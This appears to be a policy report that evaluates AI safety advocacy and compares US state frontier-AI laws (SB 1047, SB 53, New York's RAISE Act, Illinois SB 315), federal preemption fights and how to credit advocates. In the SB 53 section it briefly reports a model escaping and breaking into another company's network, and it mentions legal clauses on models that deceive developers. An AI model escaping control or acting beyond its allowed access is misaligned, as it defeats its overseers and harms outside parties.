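A new caucus, a voluntary group of members with a shared interest, is also weak evidence. The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus began on 19 November 2026 and plans to develop and endorse legislation, brief members after AI incidents and connect congressional offices with experts. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists three co-chairs and 26 other founding members. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*,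 Smalley (2026) finds it notable that seven of the 26 are Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Counting Moran, a co-chair, eight of the 29 members are Republicans.

The caucus cannot hold a markup or put a bill on the floor, and its launch announcement did not endorse a specific bill. But advocates can use its membership list to decide whom to ask for a larger commitment. Obernolte, Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, four of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors, have joined. The caucus will have been an early sign of real support if most of the other 25 members cosponsor a frontier AI bill in 2027, and mostly a way to express concern if they do not.

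Stronger signs require someone with power over the outcome to make a choice:

- a committee chair schedules a markup;
- party leaders promise floor time or publicly support adding the measure to a larger bill;
- the chair and the senior member of the other party agree on a text;
- negotiators include that text in a bill that Congress has to pass.

The permitting law had several of these signs. The chairs and senior minority members of two Senate committees negotiated it throughout the Congress, and Trump strongly supported it. The negotiators published a compromise on 30 September, changed it after other senators objected, and won a procedural vote 73 to 25 on 9 November. Trump signed it 24 days later.

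Advocates can read too much into even strong signs of progress. The Ratepayer Protection Act passed the House almost unanimously, then fell three votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says both parties' interest in AI should create openings for legislation in 2027, but that the scope and timing of any laws are uncertain under divided government. For the FRONTIER Act, the next informative events would be the publication of Trahan's full text, Obernolte's decision on whether to support it, and a date for a markup.

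## Comparing the law that passed with the law that was asked for

Once a bill becomes law, an advocate can compare the final text with the ask written down at the start. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws since September 2025. In California and New York, the legislature first passed a much stronger bill, which the governor vetoed or had rewritten, so an evaluator can compare that bill with the final law to see what the advocates gave up.

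### Scoring each provision

An evaluator can record what the group asked for and what the statute contains on scope, duty, threshold, enforcement, penalty and start date, then mark each provision as kept, strengthened, weakened or lost. The duty usually needs several entries, because a bill may require a safety plan, an audit and incident reports, and only some of these may become law.

The evaluator should compare the text that the group endorsed before bargaining began with the version that takes effect, which may differ from the one the governor first signed. A group judged against the last draft before the vote will nearly always score well, because it has already made its concessions by then. The evaluator should check the definitions as closely as the duties, because legislators can narrow a duty by redefining one term.

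Scoring a law against what the group asked for measures how much the group conceded. The group should also compare the law with having no law at all, since a law can fall far short of the request and still be a large improvement.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's frontier AI bills. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. He signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) with the final act, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

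| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Anyone who trains a covered model; operators of large computing clusters | Frontier developers, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue | Weakened |
| Model threshold | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some costly modified models | Over 10^26 operations, at any cost | Kept |
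| Safety plan | Written before training, specific enough for an outsider to check, published and followed | Published and followed | Weakened |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No equivalent | Lost |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its models down | No equivalent | Lost |
| Outside check | Independent audit every year | No equivalent | Lost |
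| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents | Weakened |
| Enforcement | Attorney general may seek fines, damages and court orders | Attorney general may seek fines | Weakened |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of the model's training computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation | Weakened |
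| Updating the threshold | State agency changes it by regulation | State department recommends changes to the legislature | Weakened |
| Start date | January 2025 for most duties; January 2026 for audits and the main fines | January 2026 | Weakened |

The most significant provision lost was the ban on releasing dangerous models. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, but the company can still release a risky model if that framework permits it.

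SB 1047 would also have required a plan that stated its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to tell whether the company had followed them. SB 53 requires only a description of how the company "approaches" ten subjects. This helps explain how xAI can comply with a short plan written in general terms.

The definition of a reportable incident changed too. Under SB 1047, the theft of model weights or a model acting without a user's request counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 counts stolen weights or a loss of control only if the event causes death or bodily injury, or amounts to a full catastrophe. If a model escaped and broke into another company's network, as happened at Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 would not treat that as a loss-of-control incident unless it hurt someone. The developer might still have to report it under a separate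 clause on models that deceive their developers.

SB 1047's maximum fines were much larger than SB 53's, but they applied only if the violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power to train, SB 1047's maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a fine for a missing document or a broken promise even if it hurt nobody.

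SB 53 also added a requirement that large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who could qualify under the law's whistleblower section. Employees who don't qualify still have some protection under California's general whistleblower law.

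### How each side described the result

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), California Governor Newsom objected that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and added a revenue test that excludes smaller companies from most duties. His stated objection to the threshold therefore does not explain why he signed SB 53, and the bill's lighter duties are a more likely reason.

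Wiener responded to the veto by saying AI companies "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he recommended SB 53 as a model for a national standard and predicted that audits could return under California's next governor. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Anthropic supported the law partly because it relied on disclosure instead of prescribing technical methods.

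*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes a law weakened by industry lobbying, with safety and liability provisions traded away. This is accurate if the law is compared with SB 1047. Wiener's more favourable view is also reasonable if the law is compared with the situation after the veto, when California had no such law.

A donor's verdict on the law depends on what the money was for. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a Senate staff analysis, names Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors. Donors who funded those groups in 2025 to win a transparency law got most of what they wanted, but the law did not achieve the aim of anyone who gave in 2024 to stop companies from releasing dangerous models.

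### Why one overall score misleads

Suppose an evaluator gives SB 53 one point for each SB 1047 provision it kept, half a point for each one it weakened and nothing for each one it dropped. SB 53 scores 5 out of 12, or 42 per cent. Combining the release ban, the shutdown duty and the audit into one row called "direct safety duties" would raise the score to 50 per cent without any change in the law.

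Equal weights also imply that the deadline for incident reports matters as much as the release ban. If an advocate gave the ban half the weight and divided the rest equally among the other rows, SB 53 would score 23 per cent. The weights can't be derived from a formula, because they depend on a view about which duties would prevent a disaster.

Adding up points also ignores how provisions depend on one another. A large fine achieves nothing if the duty it enforces requires nothing of companies, and a duty to follow a safety plan is worth less if nobody outside the company can check whether it complies. Evaluators should therefore publish the table, and set any weights before the final text is known.

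### New York's RAISE Act

New York governors can bargain over a bill after the legislature has passed it. The governor signs the original in return for legislators' promise to pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, with the agreed changes. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) says Governor Kathy Hochul has changed about one in seven bills this way.

The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected that it gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk (*New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*). Hochul signed it on 19 December but, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), wrote in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate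 specificity". The chapter amendment she signed on 27 March 2026 repealed the original article and replaced it with one based largely on SB 53.

The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as legislators passed it, with its replacement in the Senate's *S. 8828*.

| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
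| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No equivalent |
| Safety plan | Publish it, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Publish a detailed framework and follow it |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, but for a narrower set of incidents |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
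| Administration | Attorney general and the state's emergency services division | New office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers |
| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Hochul's changes removed the release ban and cut the maximum fines by 90 per cent. How serious these changes were depends partly on what someone thinks the bill was for. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the original bill, called it "centrally a transparency bill", and most of the transparency duties survived. New York also kept the 72-hour deadline that California had given up. It requires a company's framework to describe the company's practices "in detail", a phrase that SB 53 lacks and that might rule out a plan as general as xAI's.

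The timing shows why an evaluator should wait for the final text. *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025) quotes the sponsors announcing a win over "millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms" on the day Hochul signed the original bill. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the agreed version reduced developers' duties after industry pressure. An evaluator who scored the text signed that day would have counted a release ban and $30 million fines that legislators had already agreed to remove.

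### Illinois's audit law

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain. The act uses California's computing and revenue thresholds and New York's maximum fines. Its main requirements are:

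- large developers publish a safety framework and follow it, from January 2028;
- large developers hire an independent auditor every year, also from January 2028, and publish a redacted report;
- all frontier developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours;
- large developers register with the state and pay fees, from January 2027.

Summaries of the law disagree on some of these dates. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 2028 as the start of incident reporting. But the bill text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets that date only for the framework and the audit, so the reporting duty should begin when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

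To keep auditors independent, the same text bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the auditor's pay from depending on the findings.

The Illinois audit restores part of what advocates lost when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but it will start two years later than California's would have and cover less. SB 1047's audit would have covered the developer's duties to take reasonable care against critical harm and not to release a dangerous model. An Illinois auditor will mainly check whether the company has published the required documents and followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

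### Funding, rules and enforcement

A law's durability depends partly on who pays to administer it and what the administrators may do. The three states made different choices.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Power to add duties by regulation | No general power in the act | Yes, for reporting and publication | No general power in the act |
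| Who can sue for the main fines | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| First official report on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

As written, New York's law looks the most durable. Its new office will not have to compete for money in the state budget, and it can require more disclosure without another vote in the legislature. But a future governor could appoint officials who make little use of these powers. California's law depends more on the legislature, which would have to pass another bill to change the computing threshold. The legislature would also have to fund CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that the act leaves without money.

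In each state, enforcement depends heavily on one elected official. California's attorney general has to bring a civil action to collect a fine, so a donor can look for cases in court records. Incidents are harder to follow, because companies' reports of them are exempt from public records laws and the annual reports will give only anonymised totals. A year without fines could mean that companies had complied or that nobody had checked, and the totals alone may not show which. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

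### The executive order and federal preemption

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 created the task force to sue states and directed the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order could not repeal any state law. To win in court, the task force would need a legal basis, such as a conflict with a federal statute or with the constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce.

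The order did not stop New York or Illinois. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Pritzker signed Illinois's law the following July despite strong opposition from the administration. But Utah's bill died after the White House opposed it, so federal pressure may have more effect in Republican-controlled states.

If a court strikes down one provision of California's or New York's law, the rest can remain in force because both laws contain severability clauses. A federal statute could do more damage, and at least one bill, the FRONTIER Act, would displace state rules. All three states' laws partly allow for federal rules. California and New York can let companies meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard also required equivalent audits. These clauses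 make it harder to argue that the states impose duplicate work, but they cannot prevent preemption.

A provision with a late start date is more likely to be displaced before it takes effect. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year there is a 25 per cent chance that Congress or a court will displace Illinois's audit rule. The rule starts about 18 months after Pritzker signed it, so its chance of surviving until then would be 0.75^1.5, or about 65 per cent. Any such risk reduces the value of a duty that has not begun.

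### Whether developers changed their conduct

Publishing a safety framework is weak evidence that these laws work, because the largest developers were already doing it. According to the findings at the start of SB 53, such frameworks had become a voluntary industry practice among major developers, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. New York's legislature made the same finding. The laws made the practice mandatory, with fines for violations. That could matter a great deal if a company later wanted to abandon its promises, but it may change little while companies intend to keep them.

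To separate the law's effect from existing practice, an evaluator could look for:

- a company that first published a framework after SB 53 passed;
- new detail in a framework on subjects that the law lists and earlier versions left out;
- reports to the state that no company was making before;
- a release that a company delayed because it had not met its own framework, when it had ignored similar promises in the past.

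The fourth would be the best evidence, because the law would have changed not just a document but a decision about a model. But it would be hard to prove, since a company might delay a release for commercial reasons or because its own staff were worried. Internal risk summaries would be easier to attribute to SB 53, but they are confidential.

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law's effectiveness. New York's and Illinois's laws have not taken effect, so any changes they have caused so far are preparation. According to Capitol News Illinois (2026), Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market and say this creates a national standard in practice. That is plausible for published frameworks, since a company gains little by writing a different one for each state. Audits may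 spread less, because a company has to pay for them and only Illinois requires them.

### Whether weakened laws lead to stronger ones

Supporters of modest laws argue that later laws can build on them. Their best example is Illinois, which used much of the text of California's SB 53 and added an audit requirement less than a year after Newsom signed it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit rule as part of a broader shift towards verification. According to National Law Review, the Illinois bill won support from both parties and from both industry and safety advocates. Legislators may have found it easier to add one duty to a familiar framework than to write a new law.

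New York is the best example for the view that weak laws take the place of strong ones. Its legislature had already passed a release ban when Newsom signed California's SB 53. Hochul then removed the ban, using SB 53 as her template. Without that template, she might have accepted more of the original bill, but she might also have written her own weaker version or vetoed it. SB 53 may therefore have weakened New York's law and helped Illinois go further.

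The two cases also concern different duties. States have built on SB 53 by requiring more disclosure and checking, but none of the three laws forbids companies from releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. So far, the evidence supports the foundation argument better for audits than for direct limits on what companies may release.

Companies may back a law because it makes rivals adopt good practices the companies already follow, or because it requires little of them and weakens the case for something stricter. Their response to the next bill would help show which. The first explanation becomes more likely if companies that supported SB 53 also support an audit requirement in California, and the second if they oppose it on the ground that SB 53 is enough.

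Several other events would help settle the dispute. California could add audits or a release ban to SB 53, or its governor could veto such additions and cite the existing law as the reason. New York's office could use its power to demand more disclosure, or leave the rules as they are. Researchers could also compare states that have weak laws with states that have none, to see which group passes strong laws more often. That comparison would be biased towards the foundation view, because states that pass any AI law are probably already keener on regulation.

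Advocates who accept a weakened law as a foundation for stronger ones can make that view testable by predicting which provision will pass next, in which state and by when. For example, they could predict that California will require independent audits by the end of 2028.

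## Working out how much credit an advocate deserves

If California requires audits by 2028, the advocates who predicted the requirement may have had little to do with it. Anyone can check whether a law passed, but an advocate's effect depends on what would have happened without the advocate, which nobody can observe.

Suppose a bill has an 85 per cent chance of passing without a group's help and a 90 per cent chance with it. If the bill passes, the group deserves credit for the 5 percentage points it added, not for the whole law. A group that raised another bill's chances from 2 to 12 per cent did twice as much, even if that bill failed.

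An evaluator also has to decide what "without the group" means. If ARI had never existed, some of its staff and donors would probably have worked for or funded similar groups, which would then have done part of its work.

### Methods for tracing influence

One experienced funder, quoted in Candid's *Why Evaluate an Advocacy Effort?*, recalled that grantees who were asked about evaluation sent in a ream of press clips. Clips show that a group was busy. To find out whether it changed a decision, an evaluator can take these steps:

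1. Write a dated sequence of the decisions that settled the outcome, by the hour if possible, noting who made each one and what they knew. A decision that came before the group acted cannot be the group's doing.
2. Ask opponents and legislative staff what changed the result, as well as allies, and let them answer before naming the group. Opponents have little reason to flatter it, though they may want someone to blame.
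3. List the rival explanations and work out what evidence each would have left behind.
4. Compare the enacted text with the group's own draft. If distinctive wording appeared first in the draft, the group probably supplied it, but legislators might otherwise have used someone else's.
5. Compare similar places or attempts, including some where the group did little or nothing.

Comparisons of win rates mislead when advocates choose which campaigns to work on. 50CAN, an American education group, reports in FutureEd's *Electoral Advocacy* (2023) that its policy campaigns win 65 per cent of the time when they include election work and 44 per cent when they don't. It credits election work with more than 40 extra wins in a decade. But local leaders may add election work mainly to campaigns that already look promising. If those campaigns would have won 55 per cent of the time anyway, election work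 added 10 points instead of 21, and produced only about 19 of the 40 wins.

Some evaluators think it is a mistake to try to assign exact credit. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen (2012), in *Advocacy Evaluation*, advise funders to look for meaningful evidence that a group contributed to a change, rather than proof that it caused the change. They warn that if only one member of a coalition can get the credit, every member will claim it, and the coalition may suffer. This is good advice for keeping allies together, but most members of a large coalition contribute something, and a donor still needs a rough idea of how much.

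### The Senate vote on the AI moratorium

The moratorium on state AI laws is a good case for these methods because reporters followed its last days closely. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, first proposed the idea in 2024. The House passed a ten-year version in May 2025 as part of President Trump's budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate.

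Senate rules limit what a budget bill may contain, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to federal money. States that regulated AI would lose access to a $500 million fund. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), this backfired because advocacy groups warned that the states' entire $42 billion broadband programme would be at risk.

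Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the moratorium's most prominent critic in her party. She wanted to protect state laws on child safety and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of performers' voices. Axios' *Blackburn pitched watered down state AI pause* (2025) reports that in the last week of June she privately offered Cruz a shorter pause with exemptions. The table shows what happened next, based mostly on Tina Nguyen's account for The Verge, *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*.

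| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 29 June | Blackburn and Cruz agree on a five-year pause that exempts laws on child safety and performers' likenesses |
| Sunday, 9:55 pm | The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal think tank, publishes an analysis saying the exemptions probably fail |
| Monday, 8 am | Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, asks the broadcaster Steve Bannon to campaign against the deal; Bannon then speaks to Blackburn |
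| Monday, 2 pm | Industry lobbyists hear that Blackburn will try to remove the moratorium |
| Monday, 6 pm | Bannon announces on his show that she has abandoned the deal |
| Monday, 8 pm | Blackburn confirms it |
| Monday, 9 pm | She files an amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell to remove the whole provision |
| Tuesday, after 4 am | The Senate passes the amendment by 99 votes to 1 |

LawAI objected to one phrase in the deal, which listed the laws Blackburn wanted to protect but exempted them only if they placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed out that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so a court could easily find its burden disproportionate. They argued from the position of a comma that the condition covered every law on the list, not just the last. Supporters of the deal disagreed, and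 R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* says the new wording only added examples to an existing exemption.

On Monday, advocacy groups took LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders. A coalition of more than 130 organisations objected to the same phrase, in a statement reproduced in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

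### Who changed Blackburn's mind

LawAI's analysis may have influenced Blackburn's reversal. It appeared the night before, and she explained the reversal by saying there were "problems with the language" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). She had also spent the previous week trying to protect the laws that LawAI thought were exposed. But she did not publicly credit LawAI, and other people could have noticed the same flaw.

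The timing also fits pressure from Bannon and Davis. Davis says that 3,000 people contacted their senators 9,000 times that day. Bannon says he told Blackburn that his audience would support her if she withdrew, and he announced her decision two hours before she did. Both men benefit from this story, so accounts from people who do not benefit are better evidence. Republican staff members and conservative technology lobbyists tracking the votes told Nguyen that the result was entirely due to the two men. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk nonprofit that might have claimed some credit itself, said their account was basically right. However, Blackburn's spokesperson disputed that Bannon had persuaded her.

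The two explanations may describe a single chain of events. Davis told Bannon on Monday morning that the compromise was worse than the original, which is close to what LawAI had concluded ten hours earlier. If he had read or heard about the analysis, LawAI supplied the argument behind the pressure from Bannon's audience. An evaluator could settle this by asking Davis where he got the idea.

Other opponents of the moratorium had been working for weeks. MacKenzie, writing for ARI in *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, reports that the group helped organise the coalition of more than 130 groups and another of 260 state legislators, and helped collect over 25,000 petitions. Seventeen Republican governors had also asked Congress to drop the moratorium. None of this stopped Blackburn from making the deal, so it doesn't explain her reversal on its own. It may explain why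 so many other Republicans were ready to follow her.

### Whether the moratorium would have passed otherwise

Even a complete account of Blackburn's decision would not show how much it mattered. Cruz said the deal could have "passed easily" if she had kept to it. By Nguyen's count, she and two other Republicans, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, brought the Senate to a 50–50 tie, and Susan Collins of Maine then gave the amendment a majority. But Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, also lists Ron Johnson of Wisconsin as a Republican rebel. If Johnson and Collins would have voted to remove the moratorium without Blackburn, the amendment would still have passed, 51 to 49. An evaluator would need to ask the two senators' staff whether they would have done so.

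The 99 to 1 result is a poor guide to how close the fight was. Davis had urged Trump's team to stay neutral, and Republicans waited through the night for a statement from the president that never came. Once they saw that the moratorium would lose, they had little reason to defend it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

Representative Jay Obernolte, who supported the moratorium, describes its defeat in a way that leaves less credit for those who claim the victory. In Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026), he calls it "a messaging amendment" that its backers never expected to get out of committee, and says he was not surprised when the Senate removed it. A supporter has reason to play down a defeat, but policy director Gus Rossi had said in May, before the Senate removed the moratorium, that it was very unlikely to pass there, according to The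 Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025).

Both views can be right, because the moratorium's chances of passing changed. It looked unlikely to pass in May, but Nguyen reports that it seemed to have enough votes on the morning of 30 June. An advocate who acted that morning could therefore have had a large effect. The effect of a coalition that started in May is harder to estimate, because its early work may have been the reason Cruz needed a deal.

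The House was another obstacle. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene had voted for the budget bill without knowing that it contained the moratorium, and threatened to vote against the final version if it still did. The Republican majority was so small that a few such votes might have forced the moratorium's removal later.

### Hashim's doubts about the victory

Transformer editor Shakeel Hashim wrote on the Monday before the moratorium vote that AI safety advocates kept losing every major policy fight. After the vote, he admitted his mistake in *Who really won the moratorium fight?* and gave Encode, ARI and LawAI a lot of credit. But he still thought the result was more a victory for groups opposed to technology companies than for AI safety.

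Hashim's main evidence is that Blackburn accepted the moratorium when she thought it spared laws on child safety and performers' likenesses, and changed her mind only when she learned it might not. Many of the groups on her side also cared mostly about children and other immediate harms. He bets that a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, such as SB 1047, would have passed.

Whatever the senators' motives, donors who wanted states to remain free to regulate frontier AI got that outcome, and California enacted SB 53 three months later. Hashim's argument matters more for predicting the next fight, because if he is right, an opponent could split the coalition by exempting the laws that most of its members care about.

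The FRONTIER Act comes close to testing this, because it would preempt state rules on catastrophic risk while sparing laws that protect minors. It has not passed, and because it would also impose federal duties in return, its fate will not show what would happen to a narrow moratorium that offered nothing. In *Why the AI moratoriums defeat may signal a new political era*, Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described a related weakness. She said it was easy to agree on what to oppose and harder to agree on what to support.

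### The attempt in the defence bill

In November 2025, Trump urged Congress to block state AI regulation and suggested using the annual defence bill, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, had pushed for this too. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports that on 2 December he told reporters the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it, though Republicans were still looking at other places. The final bill did not include the measure.

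Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* suggests that this loss might be bigger than the one in July. The same mix of child safety groups, Trump supporters, AI safety advocates and left-wing politicians had held together, and Congress had now twice refused to preempt state laws without a meaningful federal standard to replace them.

If the July attempt at preemption had failed only because a senator changed position overnight, the second attempt should have had a good chance. It failed too, which makes broad opposition a more likely explanation and is a reason to give more credit to the groups that built and maintained the coalition.

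The comparison has limits. The defence bill was harder to use because it needed 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some Democrats. The July vote may also have discouraged Republicans from trying again, in which case the two failures are not independent. In December, leaders and committee negotiators settled the matter in private, without a public vote, so a group that claims to have stopped the measure needs confirmation from someone who was in those talks. MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* lists the state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders and unions who objected, but that doesn't show which of them the negotiators listened to.

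### Crediting a blocked bill

When advocates stop a bill from becoming law, there is no statute to examine. *When the Best Offense is a Good Defense*, by Stachowiak and Gutierrez, notes that evaluators of advocacy have focused more on new policies than on stopping bad ones. AEA365, the American Evaluation Association's blog, suggests outcomes that a defensive campaign can count, including bills that nobody introduces, bills that lose a floor vote and precedents that help in later fights.

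Advocates are hardest to credit for bills that nobody introduced, since there may never have been a threat. Most bills die without any opposition, so a group that took credit for every dead bill would be claiming many successes it didn't cause. A donor should count a block only if the measure had a real chance of becoming law, for example if one chamber had passed it or party leaders were trying to attach it to a must-pass bill. The moratorium easily meets this standard. The defence bill attempt meets it less clearly, because Scalise and the White House backed it but it never got into the final text.

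The donor then has to ask what the measure would have done. The final version of the moratorium relied partly on funding, so a state such as California might have given up its share of the fund and regulated anyway. Arnold and Bullock thought companies could probably also sue to stop states from enforcing their laws, which would have made the moratorium much harder to ignore.

A block also lasts only until opponents succeed by another route. In an invented example, a group's work raises the chance of stopping a five-year moratorium by 10 percentage points. If nothing could replace the moratorium, the group would gain half a year of state lawmaking on average. But if, after the first year, there is a 20 per cent chance each year that Congress passes an equivalent ban, the block preserves an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ years, or about 3.4 instead of 5, and the group's share falls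 to about four months.

The threat to state AI laws returned quickly. Nine days after Scalise gave up on putting preemption in the defence bill, Trump signed his executive order against those laws. Republican leaders then considered adding preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law based on notices to consumers, after xAI and the Justice Department sued over the original. No court had ruled on the suits, Broadband Breakfast reports.

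The earlier wins still helped. When Trump signed the order, Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, replied that Congress had twice chosen not to preempt state laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Opponents of preemption could not have made that argument before July. By the time Congress took up preemption again in 2026, New York had enacted the RAISE Act and Illinois was about to require audits, so a new federal law would displace more state laws.

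### Research on what lobbying achieves

A single case can show how advocates might have influenced a vote, but not how often they do. The largest study of that question, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington and found that about 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Differences in resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful campaigns.

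Lobbying may still be effective, because well-funded groups often face other well-funded groups and their efforts may cancel out. Existing policy may also reflect what wealthy interests won earlier, so they can succeed by keeping things as they are. The AI industry's larger budget does not guarantee that it will defeat AI safety groups, and a group defending existing law starts with an advantage. A successful defence therefore deserves less credit than passing a new law that looked equally difficult, unless the threat was unusually strong.

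Karam Kang estimated the effect of lobbying on enactment more directly in *Policy Influence and Private Returns to Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016). Kang collected data on all federal energy legislation from the 2007–2008 Congress and the energy industry's lobbying, and built a model in which companies choose how much to spend for or against each policy. Spending had a statistically significant but very small effect on whether a policy became law. Even so, the average return on lobbying spending was over 130 per cent, because the policies were worth so much to the companies. If a company has $1 billion at stake, raising the chance of the outcome it wants by a fifth of a percentage point is worth $2 million.

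The same reasoning could justify a donation to an AI safety group even if the donation barely changes a bill's chances, provided the bill would do enormous good. But an estimate of how much an audit law would reduce the risk of catastrophe is far less certain than an energy company's estimate of what a tax credit is worth to it. Multiplying a tiny probability by such an uncertain benefit can support almost any conclusion.

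The results of lobbying also depend on access to the right people. In *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (2006), John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman studied universities that lobbied for earmarks, which are grants that Congress directs to a named recipient. Universities gained roughly nothing from lobbying if they had no representative on the House or Senate committee in charge of spending. Those with a senator on the committee gained $11 to $17 per dollar spent, and those with a House member on it gained $20 to $36. Winning a grant is much easier than getting an industry regulated, so AI advocates should not expect similar returns.

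Experiments give the cleanest evidence because researchers choose at random which legislators to contact. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole assigned Michigan legislators to hear from constituents about a bill. Contact made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. That makes it more plausible that the calls from Bannon's audience moved some senators, although a US senator in a famous dispute hears from many more people than a state legislator does. Contact from lobbyists may do less. Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer ran four field experiments on lobbying in two state legislatures and found no effects (*The Limits of Lobbying*, 2024).

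### When every group was necessary

Even accurate claims of credit can add up to more than the whole victory. Suppose a harmful provision will fail only if a legal group finds a flaw in it, a coalition takes the flaw to senators and a broadcaster gets voters to call. Each effort costs $1 million, and stopping the provision is worth $2 million. Each group can truthfully say that the provision would have passed without its work, so each claims the full $2 million.

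| What the win required | Loss if one group had not acted | Sum of the three claims | Value of the win | Equal share for each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups | $2 million | $6 million | $2 million | $0.67 million |
| Any two of the three | Nothing | Nothing | $2 million | $0.67 million |

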